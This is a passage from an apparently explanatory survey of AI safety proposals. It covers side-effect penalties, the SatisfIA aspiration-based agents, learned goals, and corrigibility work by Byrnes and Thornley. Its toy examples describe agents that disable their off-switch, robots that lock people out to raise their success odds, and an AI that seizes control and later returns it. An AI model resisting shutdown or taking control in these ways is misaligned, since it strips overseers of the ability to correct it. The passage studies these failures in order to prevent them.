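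| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Neither failure of relative reachability comes from using states instead of rewards. In the Offset test, the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent was penalized for as long as the real vase was whole, and it put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty. The remedy is to compare each action with skipping only that action. In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures pass a similar vase test with this baseline.

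Using the starting state as the baseline would also have prevented the offsetting, but it penalizes agents for changes they didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents that used either measure with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the customer had eaten the dish, every state that contains it would have become unreachable, and the agent would have been penalized for that loss.

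In the Correction test, relative reachability penalized only losses of ability. An agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that is switched off, so it received no penalty for disabling the switch. Attainable utility penalizes both gains and losses. When Krakovna and colleagues swapped these settings, agents using either measure left the switch alone if both gains and losses were penalized, and disabled it if only losses were. But penalizing gains also penalizes improvements that people would welcome.

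Even attainable utility had to be modified to pass the off-switch test. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, with γ = 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step has a value of 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is tiny. The version that passed the test instead compared the values after each choice was followed by several more steps of doing nothing. By then, the agent is still running if it disabled the switch and off if it did not, so the difference is large.

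Attainable utility takes less computation than relative reachability. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or 6,561 pairs for the delivery robot, while Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards for attainable utility. Both measures depend on "doing nothing" being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

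Both also bring back a numerical trade-off, even if the designer wrote the task as a region in order to avoid such a trade-off. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to 0, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing and never finished if λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during operation to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but somebody still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

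### How certain is certain enough?

A target that an agent can reach seems safer than a total it can always increase. A robot whose target is for Sam to have coffee is done once Sam has it, whereas one rewarded for every cup has a reason to take over the coffee supply.

Reach probability can't exceed 1, but it is rarely exactly 1, so a robot can usually keep raising it. Suppose a delivery fails 1% of the time, and each extra precaution halves that figure. The robot could carry a second cup, then a spare battery, then lock its colleagues out of the corridor. After ten precautions the chance of failure is about 0.001%, and an eleventh would still reduce it. If the robot's only goal is to maximize reach probability, it takes every precaution it can find, because nothing in the goal limits its effort.

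A lower threshold alone doesn't solve this, because a robot that has to succeed at least 95% of the time may still aim for 99.999%. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, therefore studies agents that aim for a set level, called an aspiration, and don't maximize anything. In the basic version, the expected total has to equal the aspiration exactly. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the aspiration is a reach probability, such as 0.9.

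The agent first solves two Bellman equations, one for the highest and one for the lowest expected total from each state. These give a feasible range for every state and action. At each step, the agent picks one action with an expected total at or below its aspiration and one with an expected total at or above it. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. It then sets a new aspiration for the next state, at the same relative position within that state's range.

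SatisfIA's example is an agent that wants apples from a market, where it can buy three or six. Walking always gets it there, but the bus arrives before closing time only two thirds of the time. The feasible range is therefore 3 to 6 apples on average for walking and 2 to 4 for the bus. Suppose the aspiration is 3. This is the bottom of the range for walking, so an agent that walks always buys three apples. It is the middle of the range for the bus, so an agent that arrives by bus in time aspires to the middle of the market's range, 4.5, and tosses a coin between three apples and six. Two thirds of 4.5 is 3, so this policy also meets the aspiration exactly, although the agent comes home with none, three or six apples equally often.

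The algorithm is guaranteed to meet the aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration lies within the starting state's range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. It approximates the set of achievable combinations with simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts).

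The guarantee applies to the average outcome, and extreme outcomes can have a moderate average. As SatisfIA points out, an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could meet that goal on average by tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Many policies meet an aspiration, so the designers hope to select a safe one, but simple rules for selecting it have worked badly. In one test case, an agent must have 14 apples at the end of a week and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule that kept its aspirations near the middle of the feasible range made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule that kept each day's harvest moderate made it wait four days and harvest the maximum on the last two. Adding the rules together still produced a maximum harvest on the first day. SatisfIA has proposed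 measures that look further ahead, but warns that any combined safety score could itself be a badly written objective.

An exact aspiration can also require an agent to do worse than it could. For example, the robot whose safe route succeeds 95% of the time and whose risky route succeeds 80% of the time has to take the risky route on a third of its runs to meet an aspiration of 90%. An interval from 90% to 95% removes this requirement, because the safe route is then always acceptable. But 95% is the best this robot can do, so the interval also permits maximizing, and any restraint has to come from the additional safety rules.

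Finally, the guarantee assumes a correct model of the world and covers only the agent's own decisions. SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent that does not maximize anything might still cause another agent to maximize on its behalf, and leaves this problem open.

### Goals that an agent acquires

*Two Notions of a Goal*, a forum post on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), draws a similar distinction between target states, which an agent's actions aim at, and a success metric, which the agent uses to judge how valuable a state is. For a reinforcement learner, the reward function supplies the metric, and the target states are whatever states the learned policy heads for.

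An agent can learn the wrong target state even when its reward is right. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for bringing Sam coffee, and Sam is in the office throughout training. The robot may learn to take coffee to the office. When Sam moves to the lab, the reward still describes the task correctly, but the robot's target state is wrong.

The post also responds to Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent's habits without being something the agent pursues. It replies that an agent that keeps learning has to weigh pursuing its present targets against exploring for better ones, and needs a common quantity to compare the two. The main objection in the discussion concerned the word "success". To a programmer, success means that the AI does what the programmer wanted, which may not match any number the AI computes. The author replied that the word meant success from the agent's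 perspective. That answers the objection, but it also means a high score on the metric is no evidence that the agent is doing what anybody asked.

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes describing an agent's goals with a model of how it wants the world to be, in the same format as its model of how the world is. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they score every possible world by a few simple features, and goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind knows how the parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse a different cathedral would be. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

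A goal region also lacks scores for near misses. Ngo adds that a model lets us talk about the distance between the present and the goal, which makes no sense for a utility function. This is true of the utility function itself, but an agent that plans with one can still get a distance from its discounted values, which encode the number of steps to a goal when outcomes are certain.

The most detailed objection came from a commenter who compared goal-models to decision transformers. These systems learn to predict recorded behaviour, and act by predicting what an agent would do in a run that ends well. They work fairly well, but they don't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 90% of recorded robots crossed the ice, which works 80% of the time, and 10% went through the puddle, which works 90% of the time. Then 72% of all runs succeed by crossing the ice and 9% by going through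 the puddle. A system that imitates successful runs will therefore cross the ice eight times out of nine, although the puddle is more likely to work. Ngo calls the proposal inchoate. It would need a way to distinguish actions that are common in successful runs from actions that are likely to lead to success.

### Future states and the off-switch

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), separates preferences about the state of the world after a course of action from all other preferences. For example, a restaurant customer might keep paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, and end up with the first one again, because they enjoy making the waiter run and don't care about pizza. They seem to be wasting money if we consider only which pizza they end up with.

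Byrnes applies this to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals and does not provoke them to do so. An AI whose goal is for people to end up in control can take control now and hand it back later, which a goal for people to remain in control would rule out. Byrnes therefore sketches an AI that scores each plan on its results and on how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both.

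One commenter pointed out that earlier technical papers on corrigibility already used rewards or utilities over whole histories, so a restriction to final states can't explain why the problem remains unsolved. Another found the proposal too abstract to assess and asked for a toy mathematical version. Part of that version is easy to write. In temporal logic, "people are in control at every step" is G p, where p means "people are in control". Adding one bit of memory to record whether control has ever lapsed turns this goal into a set of extended states to stay in. The bit is part of the specification, so the agent can't reset it by handing control back.

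Defining p is harder. A third commenter argued that control depends on what would happen if people wanted to switch the AI off, whether or not they ever do. This resembles Skalse and Abate's instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting state, which no single Markov reward expresses in every environment. A preference about whether people actually press the switch can't replace this condition, because it gives the AI a reason to influence their choice. Combining the two scores in a weighted average would also let the AI give up some human control for a good enough result.

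*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that has preferences between two trajectories only if they have the same length. It therefore has no preference between being shut down after 50 steps and after 100, but it still prefers more deliveries to fewer within 50 steps. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and argues that this keeps it useful and stops it from resisting shutdown. The proposal depends on the agent's lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths, which an ordinary reward can't represent.

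Some researchers expect preferences of this kind to disappear in very capable systems. Byrnes considers three arguments for this and rejects or qualifies each:

- AIs that care only about future states will outcompete the others. Byrnes replies that an AI with mixed preferences could still be powerful enough to keep rivals from arising.
- Within one AI, preferences about the future will crowd out the rest as it reflects on them. Byrnes has seen no compelling version of this argument, and notes that people can apply their full intelligence to being a good friend.
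- Training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Byrnes takes this one seriously, and hopes that a different kind of reward function can avoid it.

A commenter raised the possibility that an AI that objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive would want its successor to have the same aim. Byrnes replied that a wish for the world to keep some property continuously, such as people staying in control, can be passed on because it doesn't mention any particular agent. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, thinks that, at least for AIs of intermediate ability, developers may not need to build systems with long-term aims that would stay safe under extreme optimization, because they may not need to give them long-term aims at all.
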